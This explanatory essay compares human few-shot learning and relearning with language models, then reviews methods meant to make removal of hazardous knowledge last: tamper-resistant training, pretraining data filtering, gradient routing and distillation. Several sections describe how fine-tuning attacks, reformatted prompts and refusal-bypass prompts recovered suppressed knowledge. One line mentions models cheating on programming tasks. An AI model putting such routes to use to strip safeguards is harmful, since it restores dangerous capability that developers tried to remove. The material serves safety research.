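When a large language model adapts after one or two examples, we can't safely assume that the behaviour was simple or that the model has just learned it. We tend to assume both when a person masters something after a single demonstration, but the model has been trained on thousands of times more language than a child hears. Research on how people and animals relearn things they seem to have lost offers a closer parallel.

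### One new word, one new character

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much a child learns from hearing a word once. A nursery school teacher took each of 19 three-year-olds aside, where there were two trays, one red and one olive green. She asked for "the chromium one", adding that she did not mean the red one. The children did not know they were supposed to be learning a word, and they could find the right tray just by avoiding the red one.

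Seven to ten days later, another adult showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children picked olive, but so did six of 20 children who had never heard the word, and the difference was not statistically significant. Children who didn't know the word perhaps picked olive because it looked unusual among the other colours. In a second test, children had to say which words were colours. Of the eight who understood the question, four accepted "chromium" and rejected an invented word, "tearval".

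Ten weeks after the first cycle, the children heard the word from their teacher twice more. By the end, only one child had learned it completely, and eight had learned nothing. Most of the others had learned something partial or wrong, for example that "chromium" was another word for green. Carey and Bartlett called the quick first step fast mapping and distinguished it from the much longer process of learning the full meaning. Even the first step may not last, as Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) note in *Why word learning is not fast* that children rarely retain a fast-mapped word for as long as five minutes.

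Fast mapping also seems to require some earlier knowledge. Carey and Bartlett describe a 1978 experiment by Rice with 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" when shown red objects, and after 1,000 trials four still could not use "red" and "green" correctly. In the chromium experiment, by contrast, children who knew four colour words or fewer did as well as those who knew nine or more. Carey and Bartlett conclude that a child must know at least one colour word to fast-map another. But the two experiments used different tasks, so the 85 trials are not directly comparable with the single encounter in the chromium experiment.

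Adults do much better with written characters. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed 40 people one drawing of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection researchers later used to test matching networks. The participants had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 95% for guessing, 13.5% for an ordinary image-recognition network and 8.0% for a network designed for one-shot comparison.

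Lake and colleagues also built a program that matched human accuracy, with an error rate of 3.3%. It treats a character as a sequence of pen strokes and looks for the sequence most likely to have produced the drawing. It had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how much handwriting varies. When the researchers removed part of this learned knowledge, the error rate rose to 11.0%. With only five practice alphabets, the program's error rate was 4.0–4.3%, while the ordinary network's rose to 22.3–24.0%. One example was enough for the program because its designers had built in the idea of pen strokes and it had learned the rest from other alphabets. The human participants, too, had presumably been reading and writing for years.

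### Words heard and words read

People and language models differ enormously in how much earlier experience they have. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's language input, states that modern models are often trained on between 1 trillion and 10 trillion words. The table combines these estimates. The figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, are in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than words on average.

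| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion tokens |
| Many modern models | 1–10 trillion words |

Even a five-year-old who hears a lot of speech has heard less than one ten-thousandth as many words as a model trained on a trillion. In a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put the difference at a factor of between a thousand and a million.

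Since 2023, researchers have been trying to narrow this gap in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models it reviewed chose correctly 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%. Newer entries have not necessarily done better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 the best English score in the competition's multilingual track was 80.75%, after training on about 100 million words.

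These averages include some much weaker results. Models trained on 10 million or 50 million words did little better than chance on sentences that test how English forms questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Most of the models also had an advantage in these comparisons because they were trained on the same text three to ten times.

Small training sets impair few-shot learning even more than they impair grammar. The organisers of the 2025 BabyLM Challenge wanted to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with prompts, which would have required less computation. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this was impossible because the models had seen too little text to develop reliable in-context learning. It cites earlier work on induction heads, parts of a transformer that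 find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 40 times as much language as a five-year-old has heard.

A language model's ability to learn from a few examples usually comes from reading more text than any person could. Children seem to develop this ability differently. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children use what they hear more efficiently as they learn more words. Language models did not show this gain, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

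### Examples that locate a task

After so much pretraining, a model may already know how to do the task in its prompt, as Reynolds and McDonell argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). When they had GPT-3 models translate French into English, a better-worded prompt with no examples could do about as well as one with ten. Ten pairs of sentences are also too few to teach a model French. Reynolds and McDonell therefore describe the examples as locating a task the model had already learned.

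A model may need only a few examples to identify a task it has already learned. Suppose it has learned a million tasks, all equally likely before it reads the prompt. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits of information. If each example supplies 2 bits, ten examples are enough. A model that has learned a billion tasks, a thousand times as many, needs about 30 bits, which is only five more examples. The number of examples needed is therefore very weak evidence of how much the model had stored.

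If examples only help a model identify a task it has already learned, it should matter little whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 12 models, including GPT-3, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). In classification and multiple-choice tasks, they replaced the correct labels in the prompt with random ones, so a review that praised a film might be labelled "negative". Accuracy usually fell by only a few percentage points and stayed well above what the models achieved without examples. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

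Random labels are a weak test of whether models can learn from labels, though. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still correct, so the examples don't consistently support either the right answer or the wrong one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the label on every example instead. Small models mostly kept answering according to the labels' ordinary meanings. Large models followed the examples, so their accuracy against the true labels fell well below chance. Large models were also better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", which they could only have learned from the prompt.

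Models can therefore do both, and the balance depends on the model and the task. Bigelow and colleagues' model, for instance, needed many more examples to learn swapped labels than to adopt a personality trait. Wei and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions relied more on the usual meanings of labels and were less likely to follow reversed ones. Post-training can change both how readily a model learns from its prompt and what it does by default.

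If a trained-out behaviour returns after five examples, that is no evidence that the model had little of it left, because the examples may have located a large, intact ability. The return also doesn't prove that the behaviour had survived, which only a comparison with a control could show. Comparing the model to a human few-shot learner encourages readers to assume instead that the examples taught the behaviour.

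### People bring prior knowledge too

One could object that this contrast is unfair to people, who don't start from nothing either. Frank lists several possible reasons why children need so much less language than models do. Evolution may have given infants some basic knowledge of objects, people and events. Children also see, touch and hear the things that words refer to, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them. A word count leaves out this experience. Testing may also explain some of the gap, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help and give models complex ones.

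The objection is largely right, and the experiments with colour words and characters support it. It weakens the claim that people learn from few examples while models only retrieve what they know. But researchers can still infer little about prior knowledge from the number of examples, in people as well as in models. In practice, they can sometimes control exactly what a model was trained on, whereas nobody can raise a child without colour words to find out how that affects later learning.

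Lake and Baroni (2023) showed that a network can generalise from a few examples in a human-like way without training on trillions of words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they taught 25 people an invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating a circle three times. After studying 14 examples, the participants correctly worked out the circles for new combinations of words about 81% of the time.

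Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with different meanings for the words. Given the same examples as the participants, it answered correctly about 82% of the time and made similar mistakes. Some of that similarity arose because the researchers had deliberately included typical human errors in the practice answers. The network's flexibility depended on practice with closely related tasks, and it failed completely on some tests that required longer outputs or unfamiliar sentence structures.

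Training the BabyLM models to predict text from a 100-million-word dataset did not produce reliable few-shot learning, but Lake and Baroni achieved it within one narrow kind of task by training a model directly on that skill. Few-shot learning therefore depends on more than the amount of training data. Neither result suggests that a behaviour recovered from a few examples must be new to the model.

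### Ebbinghaus and the history of savings

Relearning is a better comparison than one-shot learning because it begins with something the learner once had. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first systematic study of it, *Memory*, in 1885. Using himself as the only subject, he memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then timed how long he took to relearn them. He measured what had survived by the proportion of the original time he saved, and the savings scores used for models work the same way.

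Compared with first learning a set of lists, relearning it took Ebbinghaus 58% less time after about 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. He could save time even on lists he could no longer recite, so failing to recall a list did not mean he had lost it entirely.

Two features of his design apply directly to language models. He used meaningless syllables to minimise help from existing knowledge, for the same reason that Kaleem and Deeb and Roger used facts about invented people. He also compared the time a person took to relearn a list with the time that person had first taken to learn it. Developers rarely have such a baseline for a behaviour from pretraining, because the model learned it along with everything else and nobody counted the examples it needed.

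However, the cause of the loss differs. Ebbinghaus's memories faded while he waited, but a stored model loses nothing unless further training or something else changes its weights. The decline from 58% to 21% therefore does not predict how savings will change in a model. A closer equivalent to waiting would be the amount of unrelated training since the suppression, although that training can also bring a behaviour back.

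### Extinction and its reversals

Animal experiments on extinction resemble deliberate suppression more closely. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a mild electric shock until it freezes at the tone alone. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the rat stops freezing. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (Bouton, 2004) reviews many such experiments and concludes that extinction does not destroy the original learning. The animal learns that the tone is now safe, and this new learning depends heavily on the context in which it took place.

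The main evidence is that the old response can return in several ways. The table compares these with the most similar results from language models, though similar results may have different causes.

| Name in animal research | What brings the response back | Most similar result in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes after extinction | None, because stored weights do not change with time |
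| Renewal | The animal leaves the place where extinction occurred | Misleading cues regained most of their effect when Gupta and colleagues moved them to the end of the prompt |
| Reinstatement | The shock occurs again without the tone | Training on general knowledge restored unlearned facts in one of Singh and colleagues' models |
| Rapid reacquisition | The tone and the shock occur together again | Jain and colleagues' models relearned plot twists faster at first than a model that had never seen any |

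Renewal is probably the most useful of these comparisons. A rat that learned to fear the tone in one cage and stopped fearing it in another will often freeze again in the first cage, and may also freeze in a third cage it has never seen. The original fear carries over to new places more easily than the lesson that the tone is safe. If suppression in models is similarly narrow, a test that uses the same kinds of prompt as the training will make the suppression look more complete than it is.

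Reinstatement is the loosest match in the table, because a shock reminds the rat of one half of what it learned, while general knowledge questions have no direct link to the forgotten facts. Training on these questions may have restored a general habit of answering, or undone part of a change that affected many facts at once.

Reacquisition is not always rapid, either. In some of Bouton's own experiments, rats relearned a fear more slowly than other rats learned it for the first time, particularly if they relearned it where it had been extinguished. A change of context could bring the original fear back, so it had not been erased. Broad misalignment may have returned slowly in He and colleagues' suppressed models for a similar reason. A model could meet the practical standard for removal in one setting and fail it in another.

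Extinction also differs from most safety training. The rat hears the tone and nothing follows, whereas developers usually train a model to give another answer, such as a refusal. Counterconditioning, in which the tone that used to precede a shock now precedes food, is a closer equivalent. Bouton reports that the original response can return after this too, so teaching a new response does not by itself erase the original one.

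### Copies, resets and controls

Models are much easier to test repeatedly than animals. Testing a rat changes it, because every tone without a shock is another extinction trial. A researcher who wants to compare renewal with reinstatement therefore needs separate groups of rats or has to correct for the order of the tests. With a model whose behaviour has been suppressed, the researcher can copy the weights and try 5 examples, 50 examples or a new kind of prompt, starting from the same state each time.

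Copying also allows much more exact controls. Researchers can give two copies of a model the same training in the same order, except that one also learns an invented fact and then unlearns it. Any later difference in how fast the copies learn the fact must come from that extra training or from chance variation, which researchers can measure by repeating the runs. No two rats or children are so closely matched. Researchers have this advantage only when they study behaviours they added themselves.

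Exact copies also have a drawback. Twenty rats differ from each other, so a result that holds for most of them probably holds for other rats of the same kind. Twenty copies of Llama 3.1 8B are still one model, so repeating an experiment on them does not show what would happen in Qwen or a larger Llama. This matters because some methods worked differently in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

A suppressed behaviour does not recover spontaneously in stored weights, but the model that people use can still change over time if its developer updates it, adds a memory of past conversations or lets its context grow during a long task. The developer can record the cause of each change and, in most cases, undo it. If a suppressed behaviour reappears after six months, a developer who kept the earlier weights can rerun them on the same prompts to find out whether the change lies in the model or in its input.

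## Training methods that make removal last

Most post-training leaves unwanted knowledge in a model's weights, and later fine-tuning can bring it out. Researchers have tried training models to resist fine-tuning and keeping the knowledge out of the weights. Models trained to resist did well in their developers' own tests, but independent testers undid most of the protection. Keeping the knowledge out has lasted longer, but it requires a new or largely retrained model and doesn't stop the model from using information that someone puts in the prompt.

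| Method | Largest model tested | Further training in the main tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models | A very small version of BERT | Up to 1,000 steps | Data on the harmful task, which developers must know in advance |
| Tamper-resistant training | 8 billion weights | Usually 500 steps | About 11 points of accuracy on general knowledge |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps | A new pretraining run, plus under 1% extra computation |
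| Distilling an unlearned model | 2 billion weights, but 100 million in most tests | 500 steps | 60–80% of the computation for retraining |

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used the same two loops to look for weights from which a model learns a harmful task slowly. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. In the outer loop, it changes the starting weights θ to make that fine-tuning less successful while keeping the model good at a useful task:

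θ ← θ − η ∇ [L_useful(θ) − (1 ÷ K) Σ L_harmful(θₖ)]

θₖ stands for the weights after k simulated steps, each L is a prediction error, and η is the step size. The minus sign inside the brackets makes the outer loop raise the error on the harmful task.

Starting far from the harmful solution isn't enough. Suppose a model has one weight, and each fine-tuning step halves its distance from the value the harmful task needs. A weight that starts 1 away gets within 0.01 of that value in seven steps, and one that starts 1,000 away does so in 17. In a network with many weights, the outer loop can instead look for starting weights from which fine-tuning on the harmful task gets stuck at a poor solution, which is how Henderson and colleagues explain their method.

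The researchers tested the method on a very small version of BERT, an early language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to keep recognising each person's profession but resist learning their gender. An untrained network could learn gender from ten of the original biographies, so the researchers first made the task harder by replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their". They then fine-tuned the protected model to recognise gender, using the best of 50 combinations of settings. It did about as badly as an untrained network, whatever the number of examples.

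The protected model had therefore lost even the general advantage that pretraining usually gives. Without the inner loop, the protection had no visible effect after fine-tuning, but 16 simulated steps were enough to resist up to 1,000 steps of real fine-tuning.

The experiment covered one pair of tasks, and the developers had to know the harmful task in advance. Henderson and colleagues also left open whether a protected model could still learn other useful tasks, and learning such tasks is much of the reason for releasing a model that people can adapt.

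### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), first suppresses the unwanted knowledge and then trains the model to keep it suppressed. PEARL lets a model practise recovering from the start of a bad answer, whereas TAR simulates changes to the weights. Its objective is to minimise

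λ_T × E[L_T(attack(θ))] + λ_R × L_R(θ)

The term attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, and E is the average over many such rounds. L_T is high when an attack has worked, and L_R is high when the model has lost other abilities. The two constants λ set the balance between L_T and L_R. To save computation, TAR leaves out the gradient of a gradient, as first-order MAML does.

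The choice of L_T mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model simply to raise the attacker's prediction error, the error became enormous in the first few steps of an attack, then quickly fell. They had more success training the model to have high entropy after an attack, meaning that its probability is spread over many possible tokens. Entropy has an upper limit, so the training can't raise it indefinitely. With this objective, the attacker's error stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

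Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, while most of the real attacks in the tests lasted 500. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, averaged over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. General knowledge means accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard, measured before any attack.

| Subject and safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | Hazardous knowledge after attacks |
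|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

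In biology, fine-tuning recovered 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed but only 17% of what TAR had removed. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7.5 to 12.6 points, a far larger drop than RMU caused.

TAR worked less well for refusals. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get round the model's refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

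### When later training differs from the simulation

The average in TAR's objective covers only the attacks the developers simulate, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model will resist other kinds of training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up less well against some methods and settings outside the simulated range. They could repair a particular weakness, but someone with the model's weights can keep looking for others.

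In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the models released by the developers of TAR and of RepNoise, another method meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack raised biology accuracy above 60%, close to that of the unprotected Llama. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs. Small changes to the training software or settings made several attacks more reliable.

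Running an attack only once can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Averaging across attacks can also hide failures. If 25 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and one restores it to 70%, the average is 31.5%, but an attacker needs only the attack that worked. An earlier version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, and Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations of one approach on the same data.

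They also found that the knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless material that TAR was supposed to preserve largely restored the answers to hazardous biology questions, although that material should not have taught the model those answers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. An early TAR model's biology accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without further training when the researchers presented the questions in a different format. A later version no longer had this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

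In some runs, TAR still made recovery harder. Qi and colleagues traced this to instability at the start of fine-tuning, when very large weight changes probably damaged the model. An attacker who avoids the instability recovers the knowledge. Slow relearning in such a model is therefore not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Qi and colleagues recommend that AI developers limit their claims about safeguards. Safe makers already do this with their products. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may still stop ordinary users from weakening a model by accident. Even resistance to all fine-tuning would leave other attacks possible. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts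 or internal values with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, without changing its weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge of a subject that was absent from a model's pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for words on a list. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data.

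The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last, more specialised part of pretraining and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the pretraining computation, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated tests.

A model can do well on the WMDP benchmark without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest option, for example, gets 46% of the biology questions right. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this harder test.

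The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the post-training safeguards tested. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of those safeguards.

These models resemble a control that was never taught the subject, which most unlearning studies lack. Since they have little or no old knowledge to recover, the test measures how much training it takes to teach them the subject. The amount is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data, and one fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computation.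 They note that WMDP's datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages, although the person using it could often find them too.

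Adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models worse at using relevant text supplied in the prompt. It also helped against prompts with 16 worked examples, where filtering alone had done worse than circuit-breaking alone. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the relevant text in the prompt.

A provider that keeps its weights private could filter hazardous biology out of the model and give vetted researchers access to that knowledge in a separate database. The model could then use the database to help a vaccine laboratory, while other customers would use the same model without access to the database.

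### Why filtering suits knowledge better than tendencies

Filtering out toxic and other harmful text has been less successful. In two earlier projects, models trained on data filtered this way were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

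They suggest that the difference depends on what the behaviour requires. Laboratory procedures involve precise steps that appear in only a small share of documents, but a model needs no such rare facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. The same reasoning probably applies to cheating on programming tasks, since a developer can't filter out everything a model could use to cheat without also removing what it needs to program.

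Teaching the models false information didn't improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous texts to include errors, then added them to the last part of pretraining. They expected this to make the true facts harder to learn, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the scattered errors did not teach a coherent false belief.

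Since these experiments used models of a single size, they can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. *DETER* (2026) describes later work by Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that this did less damage to other knowledge and became more effective with scale. It also worked despite labelling errors, given enough pretraining computation, but was less effective when started later in pretraining.

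*DETER* studies a method that suppresses the target knowledge at intervals during pretraining. The method is meant to make that knowledge harder to learn later without reserving any of the model's weights for it.

### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) warns that labelling is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little missed text could teach them something dangerous. Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging, but both concerns still justify having a method that works despite labelling mistakes.

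*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced one that controls where in the network a model learns from each text. Ordinary training lets every text change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask, which in its simplest form can be written as

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the gradient for weight i on text x, and the mask mᵢ(x) is usually 0 or 1. For a text about the unwanted subject, the mask is 1 only for a small group of weights the developer has set aside. After training, the developer removes those weights, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

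*Beyond Data Filtering* tested a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. One experiment removed a language from a model trained on artificial bilingual text, and another removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the variant kept more of the wanted knowledge for a given amount of removal than filtering or the original method. One possible reason is that the reserved weights already predict text on the subject well, so a mislabelled document produces smaller gradients and teaches the other weights less.

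The developer still has to choose the subject before pretraining and give up part of the network. But one training run could produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else, while filtering would require two.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test whether models that behave identically also contain the same knowledge. They pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. A new network with random weights also learned to copy the control's outputs.

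The researchers next trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, while the new network learned at about the control's speed. A similar experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. The formerly bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that its outputs did not reveal. Matching the outputs of a never-taught model, even perfectly, therefore does not prove that a model has lost knowledge it once had.

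In practice, a developer has no model to copy that was never taught the unwanted behaviour. Lee and colleagues instead suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods and used the result as the teacher. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control. Savings in those cases were near zero, which is one of the few results that come close to the practical standard for removal.

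The method needs a good teacher model. In arithmetic, students trained from a teacher unlearned with RMU resisted relearning less than students of the other teachers. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues started from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

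θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its strength and α determines how much of the old model to erase. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the change here comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers also found that α mattered much more than β. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the model. The strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

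Languages and arithmetic operations are easy to separate, but dangerous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology. In tests on hazardous knowledge with Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 points on average. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google used for pretraining. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could get better results at little extra cost by unlearning before it distils. The main tests also ran for only 500 steps, a twentieth as many as the longest test of filtering.

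### Private and public weights

How long a safeguard has to last depends on who can train the model. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect customers' data, test the resulting model and withdraw access. It can also control the training, for example by adding safety examples or limiting how much the opening words of answers change. Inspecting the data isn't enough, because harmless examples can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues caution that monitoring can be difficult and that fine-tuning services have allowed customers to remove safeguards.

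Once the weights are public, none of these controls apply. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or recall them. Releasing weights only to approved users offers limited protection. Meta did this with its first Llama model, and the weights leaked online. Henderson and colleagues note that licences are also limited, since they work only if someone can identify violators and take legal action against them.

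### Testing what fine-tuning could bring out

If people can remove a model's safeguards, its developer should decide whether to release it based on what the model could do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the developers of leading open-weight models were rigorously testing for this. Meta, for example, generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

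OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes such a test for gpt-oss, in which researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for the biology tasks and trained the model on hacking competitions for cybersecurity.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

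This is a better basis for a decision than the refusals of an unmodified model, because it measures abilities that safety training may only have hidden. Giving the model web access also covers some of the information that filtering would have kept out of its weights. But the result is a minimum, because someone with better data or a later method could bring out more ability, and the weights will still be public.

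Another weakness of the comparison with other open models is that it can allow each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last. A long series of releases can then add a great deal of risk without any single one failing the test. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available, but a fixed limit such as the "High" level avoids this gradual increase in risk.

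### The dispute over open weights

The dispute over open weights was still active in October 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states two of the critics' concerns in its title. It also reports researchers' view that China, which has embraced open-weight models, is catching up with the United States in AI capability. Supporters of open weights can argue from this that American restrictions would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers, while critics can argue that increasingly capable models are going to people whom nobody can monitor.

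O'Brien and colleagues summarise the case for openness as transparency, research and a wider distribution of power. Work on recovery shows the research benefit, since most experiments on unlocking hidden abilities and relearning forgotten facts used Llama, Qwen, Mistral or other open models, and outsiders could not have tested TAR so thoroughly without its weights. However, a company that keeps its model private can stop a misuse after discovering it, while known flaws in an open-weight model remain in every existing copy.

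Part of the disagreement is about whether technical safeguards can ever narrow this difference. Henderson and colleagues argue that safeguards could benefit supporters of openness, because regulators who see frequent misuse may otherwise restrict access. A more sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, accepts that safeguards are improving but argues that the barriers are still far too low. It adds that AI may soon help attackers with the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, which would leave cost as the only protection.
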